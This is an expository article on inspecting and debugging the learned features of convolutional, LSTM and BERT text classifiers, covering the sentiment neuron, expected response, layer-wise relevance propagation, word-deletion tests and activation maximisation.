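# Inspecting and debugging the learned features of recurrent and transformer text classifiers

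## Text classifiers and the features they learn

A text classifier is a program that assigns text one of a fixed set of labels. Examples include spam filters and systems that sort product reviews into positive and negative, or news stories by topic. Most research on the task since the mid-2010s has used neural networks. Training adjusts a network's weights until its outputs match the labels on a set of example texts, and the network learns to respond to patterns of words that no person chose. When the training texts are few or lopsided, some of these patterns are bad. For example, a network trained to tell surgeons from nurses by their biographies may treat "she" as evidence of nursing.

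Debugging such a network means finding the bad patterns and removing them. The difficulty depends a good deal on the type of network. In convolutional networks, an older design that scans for short phrases, one can list the phrases that activate each learned feature. One cannot make such a list for recurrent networks, such as the LSTM (long short-term memory) and the GRU (gated recurrent unit), or for transformers such as BERT.

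### Features and the final layer

Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), in *FIND*, divide a deep text classifier into two parts. The first part turns the text into a vector of numbers, **f** = (f₁, …, f_d), in which each entry is one feature. The second part is a single layer that weighs those features:

$$\mathbf{p} = \mathrm{softmax}(W\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b})$$

Here **p** holds one probability per class. The matrix W has a row for each class and a column for each feature, and **b** adds a constant to each class's score. The softmax function exponentiates each score and divides the results by their sum, so the probabilities add up to one.

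Nearly all the difficulty sits in the first part, because anyone can read the second. Column i of W lists how much feature i adds to the score of each class per unit of activation (the value that the feature takes on a given text). Only differences between scores matter to the softmax, so with two classes the whole final layer reduces to one line:

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{pos}}}{p_{\text{neg}}} = \sum_i \left(W_{\text{pos},i} - W_{\text{neg},i}\right) f_i + \left(b_{\text{pos}} - b_{\text{neg}}\right)$$

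In a restaurant review classifier trained by Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, one feature had a weight of 0.209 for the positive class and 0.385 for the negative class. Although both weights are positive, the feature is evidence for a negative review, because each unit of activation shifts the log-odds by 0.176 toward the negative class. With more than two classes, *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg, 2018) assigns a feature to the class for which it has the largest weight. This works only if the final part of the classifier is a single linear layer. *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2019) notes that designers can add hidden layers there. It is then much harder to say which class a feature supports.

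Someone who knew what makes each feature large would know most of how the classifier chooses its labels, and could disable the features that respond to the wrong things. The FIND debugging method is based on this idea.

### Why convolutional features are readable

A convolutional text classifier first replaces each word by a vector, its embedding. A filter is a block of weights as wide as a few words, usually two to four. The network slides the filter along the text and takes its inner product with every run of words of that width (an *n-gram*). Max pooling then keeps only the largest of these scores, and an activation function called ReLU replaces it by zero if it is negative:

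$$f_j = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\max_i \langle \mathbf{u}_i, \mathbf{v}_j \rangle\right)$$

where **u**ᵢ is the n-gram that starts at word i and **v**ⱼ holds the weights of filter j.

Taking the maximum makes each feature readable because its value comes from exactly one n-gram. Jacovi and colleagues point out that n-grams which no filter selects have no influence on the decision. The networks in *FIND* had 30 filters, so a review of 150 words reached the final layer as at most 30 short phrases. A filter can be summarised by collecting the phrases it selected across the training texts. One filter of width two selected "love love", "love my" and "loves his", which would be enough for most people to see what it does.

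A filter's score for a phrase is the sum of a score for each word. In a model of electronics reviews, Jacovi and colleagues found a filter that gave "still working perfect" a score of 6.42, with 1.58 from "still", 1.22 from "working" and 3.62 from "perfect".

They also found that many of the selected phrases are accidental, because max pooling returns a phrase even when nothing in the text suits the filter. To remove these, they set a threshold for each filter so that the network's label matched the filter's class in 75% of the cases above it. Zeroing everything below the threshold eliminated about 44% of the pooled values and slightly raised accuracy. A single filter can also detect more than one kind of phrase. One positive filter trained on Yelp reviews responded to phrases like "was super intriguing" and also to "go wrong", because Yelp reviewers overwhelmingly write "can't go wrong".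 Some filters also suppress negated phrases. One scored "is extremely useful" at 9.5 but "is not useful" at only 2.86, because "not" in the middle position subtracts 3.4. These findings make the summary longer, but it is still a list of phrases.

### LSTMs

A recurrent network works through the text one word at a time and carries a vector, the hidden state, from each word to the next. In an LSTM, gates control what enters this memory, what stays there and what comes out. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, give the standard equations for the step at word t:

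$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbf{z}_t &= g(W_z \mathbf{x}_t + U_z \mathbf{y}_{t-1} + \mathbf{b}_z) && \text{cell input}\\
\mathbf{i}_t &= \sigma(W_i \mathbf{x}_t + U_i \mathbf{y}_{t-1} + \mathbf{b}_i) && \text{input gate}\\
\mathbf{f}_t &= \sigma(W_f \mathbf{x}_t + U_f \mathbf{y}_{t-1} + \mathbf{b}_f) && \text{forget gate}\\
\mathbf{c}_t &= \mathbf{f}_t \odot \mathbf{c}_{t-1} + \mathbf{i}_t \odot \mathbf{z}_t && \text{cell state}\\
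\mathbf{o}_t &= \sigma(W_o \mathbf{x}_t + U_o \mathbf{y}_{t-1} + \mathbf{b}_o) && \text{output gate}\\
\mathbf{y}_t &= \mathbf{o}_t \odot h(\mathbf{c}_t) && \text{cell output}
\end{aligned}$$

The vector **x**ₜ is the embedding of the current word, and **y**ₜ₋₁ is the cell output from the word before. The W matrices weigh the current word, the U matrices weigh the previous output, and the **b** vectors are constants. The sign ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The function σ is the sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so each gate acts as a dial. The functions g and h are usually tanh, which squeezes numbers into the range from −1 to 1. (The forget gate **f**ₜ, with its time index, has nothing to do with the feature vector **f**.)

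The cell input is the new content that the current word could add to the memory. The input gate sets how much of this content is added, the forget gate sets how much of the old memory is kept, and the output gate sets how much of the memory is passed to the output **y**ₜ. Most papers call **y**ₜ the hidden state, although an LSTM also carries **c**ₜ forward. A GRU works similarly but has two gates and no separate cell state.

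The classifier still needs one fixed-length vector for the whole text. The simplest choice is the output at the last word. A better choice at the time was a bidirectional LSTM with max pooling. One LSTM processes the text forwards and another backwards. The network joins their outputs at each word, then takes the maximum of each coordinate over all the words. *Supervised Learning of Universal Sentence Representations from Natural Language Inference Data* (Conneau, Kiela and colleagues, 2017) tested this design against six other sentence encoders. In judging whether one sentence follows from another, it reached 84.5% accuracy, compared with 78.2% using the average instead of the maximum and 80.7% using a plain LSTM's last output. The bidirectional LSTMs in *FIND* also used this design, with 15 units in each direction and therefore 30 features.

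### Transformers

A transformer processes all the words in a text at once. The best-known transformer for classification is BERT. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) first trained it to fill in masked words in books and Wikipedia, then fine-tuned it on labelled examples. BERT splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000, and puts a special classification token in front. Each token starts as a vector of 768 numbers that encodes its identity and position.

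Twelve layers then update these vectors. Each layer has 12 attention heads followed by 3,072 neurons. A head compares each token with every token in the text, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one, and passes on a weighted sum of information from those tokens. The neurons work on each token separately. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the token's 768 entries and applies an activation function, and another set of weights turns the neurons' outputs back into 768 entries. The base model thus has 144 heads and 36,864 neurons.

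The final layer receives only the last vector computed at the classification token. Its 768 entries are the features **f**, and fine-tuning adds a matrix W with one row of 768 weights per label. Common implementations insert another tanh layer of the same size before W. Devlin and colleagues note that this vector is not a meaningful summary of the text before fine-tuning, so its features are specific to the particular classifier.

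### Which classifiers are in use

Fine-tuned encoders of the BERT family are still a standard choice for fixed-label tasks, and prompted large language models are the main alternative. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared three such encoders with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by macro F1, which combines precision and recall and weights every class equally. The best language model won on IMDB film reviews (96.5 to 94.8), the two sides tied on short sentiment phrases (94.4), and the encoders led on news topics (94.6 to 91.4) and encyclopedia categories (99.4 to 98.8). A million news requests cost $6 to $10 with an encoder and $276 to $1,272 with a language model. Newer models have since overtaken both language models, so the accuracy figures may not hold for current ones. This caution applies more strongly to *Advances in Pre-trained Language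 Models for Domain-Specific Text Classification* (2025), a review that ranks language models well behind fine-tuned ones but takes its examples from the generation of GPT-3 and PaLM. The choice also affects debugging, because a customer who prompts a model over the internet receives only a label and cannot inspect any features.

Recurrent networks have mostly fallen out of use for text classification. In *Mental Multi-class Classification on Social Media*, Hasan, Saquer and Zhang (2025) sorted Reddit posts by mental health condition and got F1 scores of 91 to 99% per class from RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. A bidirectional LSTM with an attention layer came close, at 88 to 98%, and trained in about one hour instead of four. But it took its word vectors from BERT, and the very low compute reported for it seems to leave out the BERT pass that produces them. LSTMs using older, fixed word vectors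 failed almost completely. This was probably partly because of the training set-up, since earlier LSTMs did well on such vectors, and the best learning rate in the search was 10⁻⁶ throughout, which is tiny for a recurrent network trained from scratch.

Recurrence has lasted best on very small chips, where the input is mostly sensor data. *From Compression to Deployment* (2026) fits a compact gated network into 16 kB of storage, where even a modest LSTM would need more than 50 kB. *mGRADE* (2025) offers another small gated design for chips with a few megabytes of memory. Transformers are starting to be used on very small chips too. *Towards Real-Time ECG and EMG Modeling on μNPUs* (2026) describes several recent attempts, and *STEdgeFormer* (2026) reports a language model of about 4 million parameters that runs on a microcontroller with a 40-millisecond delay.

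### Why LSTM and transformer features are harder to read

After ReLU, a convolutional feature is zero or positive, so its column in W determines which class it supports. An LSTM output lies between −1 and 1, and the entries of BERT's final vector can also be negative. A feature with a larger weight for "positive" than for "negative" is therefore evidence for "negative" when its value is below zero. Describing such a feature requires knowing what lowers its value as well as what raises it. A value near zero is ambiguous, because the text may not have affected the unit or, as Arras and colleagues warn, positive and negative contributions may have cancelled.

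Context is a bigger problem. In the convolutional filter above, "perfect" in third position adds 3.62 in every text. An LSTM has no such constant. Starting from an empty memory and applying the cell state equation repeatedly gives

$$\mathbf{c}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big(\prod_{s=t+1}^{T} \mathbf{f}_s\Big) \odot \mathbf{i}_t \odot \mathbf{z}_t$$

The contribution of word t depends on **i**ₜ and **z**ₜ, which both depend on the words before it, and on every later forget gate. If a unit's forget gate stays at 0.9, only 12% of a contribution is left 20 words later. Max pooling still selects one position in the text for each feature, but that position does not identify a phrase, because the forward value at word 40, for example, already contains the effects of words 1 to 39. In BERT, each token's vector includes information from both sides from the first layer on, and no final step selects a phrase.

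Information also spreads over many units. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues disabled 20 of the 30 features in their networks, in different combinations. At worst, macro F1 on restaurant reviews fell from 0.799 to 0.763 for the LSTM and from 0.732 to 0.599 for the convolutional network, and on a four-way product task it fell from 0.820 to 0.734 for the LSTM and from 0.829 to 0.556 for the convolutional network. Much of what the disabled LSTM units encoded was evidently available in the other ten. A correct description of one unit may therefore cover only a small share of what the network has learned about a pattern. Single units may also be the wrong thing to describe, so some researchers train sparse autoencoders to find features that are not single units.

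### Explaining a prediction and describing a feature

Jacovi and colleagues distinguish *prediction interpretability*, which concerns why a network gave a particular text its label, from *model interpretability*, which concerns what the network has learned in general. Many tools address prediction interpretability. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), for example, passes the output score back through the network layer by layer until each word of the text has a share of it. In *The Role of Interactive Visualization in Explaining (Large) NLP Models*, Brath, Keim and colleagues (2023) discuss both highlighting the important words in an input and drawing visual summaries of a model's layers or nodes.

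An explanation of a single prediction can make a reasonable feature look like a bug. For the "go wrong" filter, it might highlight the phrase as evidence for a good review, which looks like a mistake unless the reader knows that "go wrong" nearly always follows "can't" or "won't" in the full set of reviews. Explanations of single predictions can also miss a harmful feature. If the feature does not activate on the texts someone checks, it will not appear in any of their explanations, however accurate each one is.

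Many single explanations can be combined to describe a feature. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues start LRP from the feature's value rather than the output, repeat this for every training text, and collect the highest-scoring words in a word cloud, with stronger words shown larger. Brath and colleagues note that word clouds are popular but controversial, since the position and colour of a word usually mean nothing. Collecting words this way loses little for a convolutional feature, whose phrases were already separate, but for an LSTM unit it removes the context that gave each word its effect. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues found in their experiments that word clouds worked less well for LSTM features, and in 2020 they called understanding recurrent features in text classification an open problem.

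## Describing a recurrent unit by the words that drive it

For each convolutional filter, max pooling selects one phrase from every text, which produces a list of phrases that describes the filter. For a recurrent unit, the list must be compiled separately, and its contents depend considerably on the method. The oldest method is to read the passages on which the unit is most active. A more systematic one averages how much the unit changes each time the network reads a given word. A third method uses LRP to divide the unit's value among the words of each text, then collects the words with the largest shares.

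### Reading the passages where a unit is most active

To describe a recurrent unit by the words that drive it, one runs the trained network over a large set of texts and records the unit's activation after every word or character. One then sorts the passages by activation and reads those at the top, as well as those at the bottom, since an LSTM unit's activation can be negative. Finally, one guesses what the passages have in common.

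In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015) trained LSTMs to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the Linux kernel source code. They then printed passages with characters coloured red where a unit of the cell state was near −1 and blue where it was near +1.

Some units had an obvious function. One started high after each line break and fell slowly until the next, so its value tracked the position in the line. Others switched on inside quotation marks, inside comments, or in the parentheses that follow an "if" in computer code, and one grew stronger with each level of indentation. Line breaks come about every 70 characters in the novel, and the LSTM predicted them clearly better than a model that could use only the previous 20 characters. The first unit may explain this advantage, but Karpathy and colleagues did not switch it off to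 see whether the advantage disappeared.

The quotation unit stayed on through a quotation of about 230 characters, which is surprising because training passed error signals back over only 100 characters. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that the unit learned from short quotations and then generalized to longer ones. With a forget gate of 0.99, only 10% of the original value would be left after 230 characters, so the gate must stay even closer to 1, or the network must keep adding to the value. The researchers did find several forget gates that were above 0.9 almost all the time.

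Karpathy estimated informally that only about 5% of the units in such networks do something a person can recognise. Someone debugging a classifier has to describe every unit that the final layer uses, including those that do nothing a person can recognise.

The quotation unit also illustrates a problem with any method that produces a list of words. Its activation is high for everything inside quotation marks, so the words with the highest activations would be whatever Tolstoy's characters said. The list would leave out the quotation marks, which a person reading whole passages will notice.

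### The sentiment neuron

The best-known readable unit is directly relevant to text classification. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained an LSTM variant with 4,096 units to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character) in 82 million Amazon reviews, without using sentiment labels. They then applied tanh to the network's final cell state and trained a linear classifier on the resulting feature vector to sort reviews into positive and negative.

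Radford and colleagues found the unit by looking at the classifier's weights. The training included an L1 penalty, which grows with the total size of the weights and pushes most of them to zero. According to OpenAI's account of the work, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the classifier used surprisingly few units, and one of them separated positive from negative reviews almost by itself. On IMDB film reviews, a threshold on this unit gave 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% when the classifier used all 4,096 units. The researchers concluded that the unit held almost everything the network had retained about sentiment.

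The unit also affected the text the network generated. When Radford and colleagues held the unit's value fixed during generation, the reviews were positive at +1 and negative at −1, though some of the negative reviews still contained a kind sentence or two.

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, checked how much of the sentiment the unit carries. They retrained the linear classifier on four sets of reviews, using all the units, the sentiment unit alone, or all units except that one. The table gives the accuracy in per cent.

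| Reviews | All units | Sentiment unit only | All except the sentiment unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank (films) | 91.76 | 88.52 | 91.87 |
| Rotten Tomatoes (films) | 87.52 | 84.52 | 86.96 |
| Amazon customer reviews (products) | 91.38 | 88.33 | 90.72 |
| IMDB (films) | 92.28 | 91.46 | 91.77 |

The sentiment unit is a remarkably good detector for a single number. On IMDB, a classifier that uses only this unit scores less than 1 point below one that uses all 4,096, but on the other three datasets the gap is about 3 points. Removing the unit lowers the score by almost nothing on any dataset, so the other 4,095 units must contain nearly all the same information. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on 100 randomly chosen units each, and most of these did better than the sentiment unit alone.

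Because they retrained the classifier each time, their result shows where sentiment information is available, not which units the original classifier relied on. Availability still matters for debugging, because if a network spreads a bad pattern over its units like this, disabling the one unit with a clear description will leave most of the pattern in place. A retrained final layer can then recover the pattern from the other units.

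*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* describes something similar in transformers. Sentiment lies mostly along a single direction in the activation space, and intervening on this direction confirms that the models use it. A direction is a weighted combination of units. A sentiment neuron is the special case in which one unit has most of the weight, and there is no general reason to expect this.

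The value of a recurrent unit also depends on where in the text it is read. Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every test review. With features from the final state, accuracy on the Stanford reviews fell from 91.8% to 52.2%. Adding "Terrible" instead lowered it to 72.2%. Features averaged over the whole text hardly changed. On the long IMDB reviews, one extra word had little effect, but ten cut accuracy to 50.3%. These figures are for the whole state, not the sentiment unit alone, but they suggest that sorting texts by a unit's final value can mislead, because the texts at the top may have little in common except how they end.

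The position of a change in a unit's value can also be misleading. OpenAI noted that words like "best" and "horrendous" moved the sentiment unit sharply. But in the sentence "And about 99.8 percent of that got lost in the film", the unit's value fell after "lost" and then changed by a larger amount at the end of the sentence, although "in the film" expresses no opinion. The network's estimate seems to have settled only once the sentence was complete. A method that attributes each change to the word just read would attribute most of the change here to the end of the sentence.

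### Expected response

Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, developed a method of this kind for their visual tool RNNVis. Let **s**ₜ be the network's state after word t, starting from **s**₀ = 0. The change at word t is

$$\Delta\mathbf{s}_t = \mathbf{s}_t - \mathbf{s}_{t-1}$$

These changes add up to the final state, because every state in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

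$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta\mathbf{s}_t = (\mathbf{s}_1-\mathbf{s}_0)+(\mathbf{s}_2-\mathbf{s}_1)+\dots+(\mathbf{s}_T-\mathbf{s}_{T-1}) = \mathbf{s}_T$$

If the final layer uses **s**_T as its feature vector, the score of a class is that class's row of weights times **s**_T, plus a constant, so each word adds an exact amount to the score. With max pooling, each unit's value is the sum of its changes up to the word where it peaks, and later changes do not affect the score.

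The same word produces different changes in different contexts, since the new state depends on the old one. Ming and colleagues therefore take the average. The expected response to a word w is

$$\bar{\Delta}(w) = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta\mathbf{s}_t \mid x_t = w\right] \approx \frac{1}{n_w}\sum_{t\,:\,x_t = w}\Delta\mathbf{s}_t$$

where xₜ is the word at position t and n_w is the number of times w occurs in the texts. The result is a vector with one entry per unit. To describe unit i, one computes entry i for every word in the vocabulary, ranks the words by absolute value and keeps the top few. The sign shows whether a word usually raises or lowers the unit.

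For LSTMs, Ming and colleagues apply this to the cell state **c**ₜ because it holds the long-term memory. However, the changes in **c**ₜ no longer add up to the class score, since the final layer receives the output **y**ₜ instead. If the exact sum matters, one can use the changes in **y**ₜ.

Subtracting **c**ₜ₋₁ from both sides of the cell state equation makes it clear what a response consists of:

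$$\Delta\mathbf{c}_t = \mathbf{i}_t\odot\mathbf{z}_t - (1-\mathbf{f}_t)\odot\mathbf{c}_{t-1}$$

The first term is the new content and the second is the old content that the unit forgets. A word that clears the memory, as a full stop might, lowers the unit's value when it was positive and raises it when it was negative, so the word's expected response can be close to zero even though it has a large effect every time it occurs.

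Negation causes the same trouble with ordinary words. Imagine a unit in a sentiment classifier that rises by 0.6 when the network reads "good" after "very", and falls by 0.5 when it reads "good" after "not". If the two phrases are equally common and "good" occurs nowhere else, the expected response is

$$\frac{0.6 + (-0.5)}{2} = 0.05$$

A nearly meaningless word that always raises the unit by 0.05 gets the same score as "good". "Good" would probably not make the list, although it moves the unit by an average of 0.55 in absolute value. The score also depends on how often each phrase appears in the texts. If "very good" were nine times as common as "not good", the expected response would be 0.49, and "good" might be at the top of the list for the same unit.

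This method would describe the quotation unit from *War and Peace* even less accurately. In a text with straight quotation marks, the same character opens and closes each quotation. It raises the unit's activation the first time and lowers it the second, so its expected response is about zero, even though it is the one character that controls the unit.

Showing the spread along with the average helps. Ming and colleagues did this for an LSTM with 600 units per layer, trained to predict the next word in a standard collection of English text. For each unit, they plotted the middle half of its responses to a word and a wider range from the 9th to the 91st percentile. "He" and "she" produced similar patterns across the 600 units, while "for" produced a very different one. For the invented "good" unit, a wide range around zero would have shown that the responses varied, but not that "very" and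 "not" caused the variation. Showing that would require averaging separately for each preceding word, and most pairs of words are too rare for a reliable average.

A short list of words is an incomplete description of a unit. Ming and colleagues observed that each word generally changes almost every unit and that a single unit may respond strongly to a whole set of words.

### Starting LRP from a hidden unit

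LRP handles one text at a time, so it doesn't average over contexts at the start. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues start it from a hidden unit by setting the unit's relevance to its value on the text, then pass this amount backwards. An LSTM consists mostly of weighted sums and products, and LRP needs a separate rule for each.

For a weighted sum, each input receives a share in proportion to what it contributed. Suppose neuron k computes zₖ, the sum of its inputs aⱼ times their weights wⱼₖ plus a constant. The epsilon rule sends input j the relevance

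$$R_{j\leftarrow k} = \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k + \epsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}(z_k)}\,R_k$$

where Rₖ is the relevance of neuron k and ε is a small positive number. An input that feeds several neurons adds up what it receives from each. The constant takes a share too. Arras and colleagues leave this share where it is, so it never reaches a word, whereas Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues divide the constant equally among the inputs. An activation function such as tanh simply hands its relevance on.

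The ε term is needed because contributions can nearly cancel. Suppose two inputs contribute 3.0 and −2.9, which sum to 0.1, and the relevance to divide between them is 1. Without ε, they receive 30 and −29. With ε = 0.1, they receive 15 and −14.5, and half the relevance is lost. Large values of opposite sign can therefore result from this near-cancellation rather than from either word having a decisive effect on the unit.

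When a gate multiplies a signal, as in **i**ₜ ⊙ **z**ₜ, it is less obvious how to divide the relevance between them. Arras and colleagues compared four rules. One gives all the relevance to the signal. The others split it equally, in proportion to the two neurons' summed inputs, or in proportion to the absolute values of those inputs.

Their argument for giving the gate nothing is partly intuitive, since a gate is supposed to regulate the flow of information, not be information itself. The other part is mathematical and starts from the product σ(z_g)·tanh(z_s), where z_g and z_s are the summed inputs of the gate and the signal. The sigmoid is never zero, so the product is zero only where z_s = 0. A first-order Taylor expansion around the nearest such point, which has the same z_g, approximates the product. The gate's term in this expansion contains the factor tanh(0) and vanishes, leaving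 only the signal's term. That term is not exactly equal to the product, because tanh flattens out for large inputs, but it would be exact if the signal used ReLU or no activation function.

A drawback of the rule is that "not" receives no relevance for any effect it has by closing the input gate as "good" arrives, however much this changes the unit. It receives relevance only through its influence on signals such as the cell input. In practice, this influence seems to be enough for "not" to receive noticeable relevance. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, averaged the relevances over 213 phrases like "not good" that a sentiment LSTM had labelled negative. The negation had an average relevance of 2.5 for the negative class, and the positive word had −1.4. In 347 phrases like "very good", labelled very positive, the averages for that class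 were 1.1 for the intensifier and 4.5 for the positive word. LRP thus treated "good" as positive evidence in both cases and attributed the reversal to "not", which is more useful than an average response to "good" would be.

The gates also determine how far back the relevance reaches. In the sum that gives the final cell state, the content from word t appears after multiplication by every later forget gate. LRP divides the relevance of the cell state in the same proportions. If one ignores the path from earlier outputs into the cell input, as Arras and colleagues do to keep the derivation simple, one unit's content from word t receives

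$$R_t = \kappa\left(\prod_{s=t+1}^{T} f_s\right) i_t z_t$$

Here κ is the relevance of the final cell state divided by that state's value, so κ is the same for every word. Relevance therefore fades with distance at the same rate as the content.

This fading is accurate, because the unit has lost the content. It is inconvenient when the important words come early. Arras and colleagues also propose LSTM cells whose forget gate is always 1.

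LRP and expected response account for forgetting differently. Suppose a cell state starts at zero, rises to 0.60 at "good", and then falls to 0.44 over three neutral words that add nothing, each with a forget gate of 0.9. Expected response uses the change at each word, which is +0.60 for "good" and −0.06, −0.05 and −0.05 for the neutral words. LRP started from the final cell state gives 0.44 to "good" and nothing to the others. Both sum to 0.44, but the changes make the neutral words look like evidence against whatever the unit detects. Common words that tend to follow opinions could get a spurious expected response this way.

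### Two word clouds for each unit

In the FIND method, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues use these relevances to make two word clouds describing each of the 30 features in their bidirectional LSTMs. For every training text, they sum a feature's relevance over the entries of each word's embedding to get one number per word. The three words with the highest positive relevance go into the first cloud, and the three with the most negative relevance go into the second. With 500 training reviews, a cloud collects at most 1,500 words, counting repeats, and inspecting the whole classifier means looking at 60 clouds.

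The words in the first cloud raise the feature's value, and those in the second lower it. If the final layer's weights make a high value count as evidence for a positive review, a sensible pair of clouds would have words of praise in the first and complaints in the second.

Max pooling affects which words can appear in a unit's description. A forward unit's peak value depends only on the words up to that point, so later words have no relevance for it. For a backward unit, the earlier words have no relevance. Two units can therefore have quite different words from the same review, even if they detect much the same thing, because they peak at different places or process the text in different directions.

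A word that raises the unit in some texts and lowers it in others can appear in both clouds, whereas its effects would cancel in the expected response, which is an average. Someone who saw "good" in both clouds would know that context matters, but not which contexts raise the unit and which lower it, because the clouds separate "good" from words like "very" and "not". Collecting short phrases around the high-scoring words would keep some of this information.

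Another weakness is that each text supplies a fixed number of words, so a review that barely activates the feature can add as many words to the cloud as one that activates it strongly. The cloud may then fill up with accidental words. Thresholds like those Jacovi and colleagues used to discard accidental phrases in convolutional networks could reduce this, with separate thresholds for positive and negative values.

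### The word-deletion test

The poor results of the FIND clouds for LSTM features might be due to the clouds themselves or to the relevances used to build them. The relevances have had some independent testing. If a method correctly identifies the words behind a prediction, deleting them should change the prediction more than deleting random words.

Arras and colleagues tried this with a bidirectional LSTM that sorted film reviews into five classes, from very negative to very positive. They computed each word's relevance for the correct class in the 1,849 test sentences with at least ten words. They then deleted up to five words from each correctly classified sentence, starting with the most relevant, and accuracy fell. In the misclassified sentences, they deleted the words with the lowest relevance first. These words should be evidence against the correct class, so deleting them should raise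 accuracy.

Besides the four LRP rules, the comparison also included several other methods. *Occlusion* replaces a word's embedding with zeros and measures how much the output changes. *Contextual decomposition* runs the LSTM while keeping the part of the state that comes from a chosen word separate from the rest, which requires replacing the activation functions with linear approximations. *Gradient times input* multiplies each entry of a word's embedding by the slope of the output with respect to that entry.

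When Arras and colleagues deleted the words each method ranked most relevant, occlusion, contextual decomposition and LRP with no relevance for the gates performed about equally well. Gradient times input came next, and the other three LRP rules were almost as bad as choosing words at random. Whether LRP gives a useful explanation therefore depends on the rule for the gates. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues adapted their code from earlier work by the group that proposed the successful rule, so a bad choice of rule probably doesn't explain why their word clouds were poor.

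Arras, Osman and colleagues ran the same test with up to three deleted words and put the results on a scale where random deletion scores 0 and the version of occlusion based on probabilities scores 100:

| Method | Deleting words that support the correct class | Deleting words that oppose it |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, change in probability | 100 | 100 |
| Occlusion, change in class score | 96 | 50 |
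| LRP, nothing for the gates | 97 | 49 |
| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 36 |
| Gradient times input | 66 | 31 |
| LRP, proportional shares | 15 | 11 |
| LRP, shares by absolute value | −1 | −1 |
| LRP, half for the gates | −3 | 3 |

Occlusion has an unfair advantage in this test because it measures how the output changes when a word is removed, which is nearly what the test measures. LRP comes close to occlusion on supporting words with one forward and one backward pass, while occlusion needs a separate pass for every word. Every method except probability-based occlusion was much weaker at finding words that oppose the correct class. This weakness might matter for the second cloud in each pair, which contains only words with negative relevance.

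A second experiment by Arras, Osman and colleagues avoids the unfair advantage because the right answer is known in advance. They trained 50 LSTMs, each with a single unit, to subtract one marked number from another in a sequence. A good explanation should give the first number positive relevance and the second negative relevance, each in proportion to its size, and give everything else none. LRP with no relevance for the gates did this almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.985 and −0.993, and gradient times input was nearly as good. Occlusion had correlations of 0.99 for the first number but only −0.69 for the second, and it put three quarters of the relevance on numbers that did not matter. Contextual decomposition failed on both, with correlations of −0.26 and −0.50. Arras and colleagues suspect that occlusion fails because the networks were never trained on sequences with one of the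 two numbers missing, and that the linear approximations in contextual decomposition are poor when the gates are nearly open or nearly closed.

The word-deletion tests evaluated explanations of the class score, not of hidden units. A class score combines many units, so errors in the explanations of single units can cancel out in the total. The subtraction experiment comes closer to what FIND needs, because each network has only one unit and its output is a fixed multiple of that unit's value. But a unit that subtracts two numbers is much simpler than one of 30 units in a review classifier. Neither paper includes the corresponding test for a unit in a review classifier, which would check whether deleting the words most relevant to the unit lowers its activation more than deleting random words.

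## Constructing texts that maximise a unit

Reading top passages, averaging responses and collecting LRP scores all require a set of texts, so they cannot find anything a unit responds to that the set does not contain. *Activation maximisation* constructs a new input instead. It keeps the trained weights fixed and changes the input until a chosen unit's activation is as large as possible.

### Why images are easier than text

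An image is a grid of numbers, and a network's activations change smoothly as those numbers change. Backpropagation shows which way to adjust each pixel to raise the unit a little. Repeating this many times is called gradient ascent. For an image classifier, *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) gives the objective as

$$\max_{\mathbf{x}}\; \log p(\text{class}\mid\mathbf{x}) - \lambda\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert^2$$

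The second term penalises large pixel values, and λ sets its weight. The results are mostly grey images with a few edges and patches of colour. The network responds to them strongly, but they often look unnatural.

Bäuerle and Wexler (2020), in *What does BERT dream of?*, illustrate why text can't be changed gradually as an image can. A pixel can fade from green to red, but there are no words between "green" and "red". One could apply gradient ascent to the numerical embeddings that the network receives, but the resulting vectors generally don't correspond to any word. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, found that such vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.24 to the nearest real word, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no similarity.

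Interpreting an optimised vector by its nearest words can be misleading. Lopes (2020), in *An Integrative Approach to Visualizing Recurrent Neural Networks*, tried this on an LSTM that classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. The network classified the optimised vector as positive with 98% confidence. Many of the ten nearest words were film ratings, but they included bad ones such as "3/10", probably because good and bad ratings occur in similar contexts and therefore have similar embeddings. The nearest words revealed the topic but not which ratings made the network predict a positive review. Lopes then ran all 25,000 words of the vocabulary through the network one at a time, and positive ratings scored highest.

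For single words, this exhaustive search is the better method. It's hopeless for phrases, since 25,000 words make about 10²² different sequences of five.

### The Gumbel-softmax method

Poerner and colleagues found a way to use gradients and still end with real words. They represent a text of T words as a table **X** with T rows and V columns, where V is the vocabulary size and each row has a 1 in the column of its word and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying **X** by the embedding matrix M gives the embeddings, so the unit's activation is f(**X**M). The method then relaxes the requirement that **X** contain only zeros and ones.

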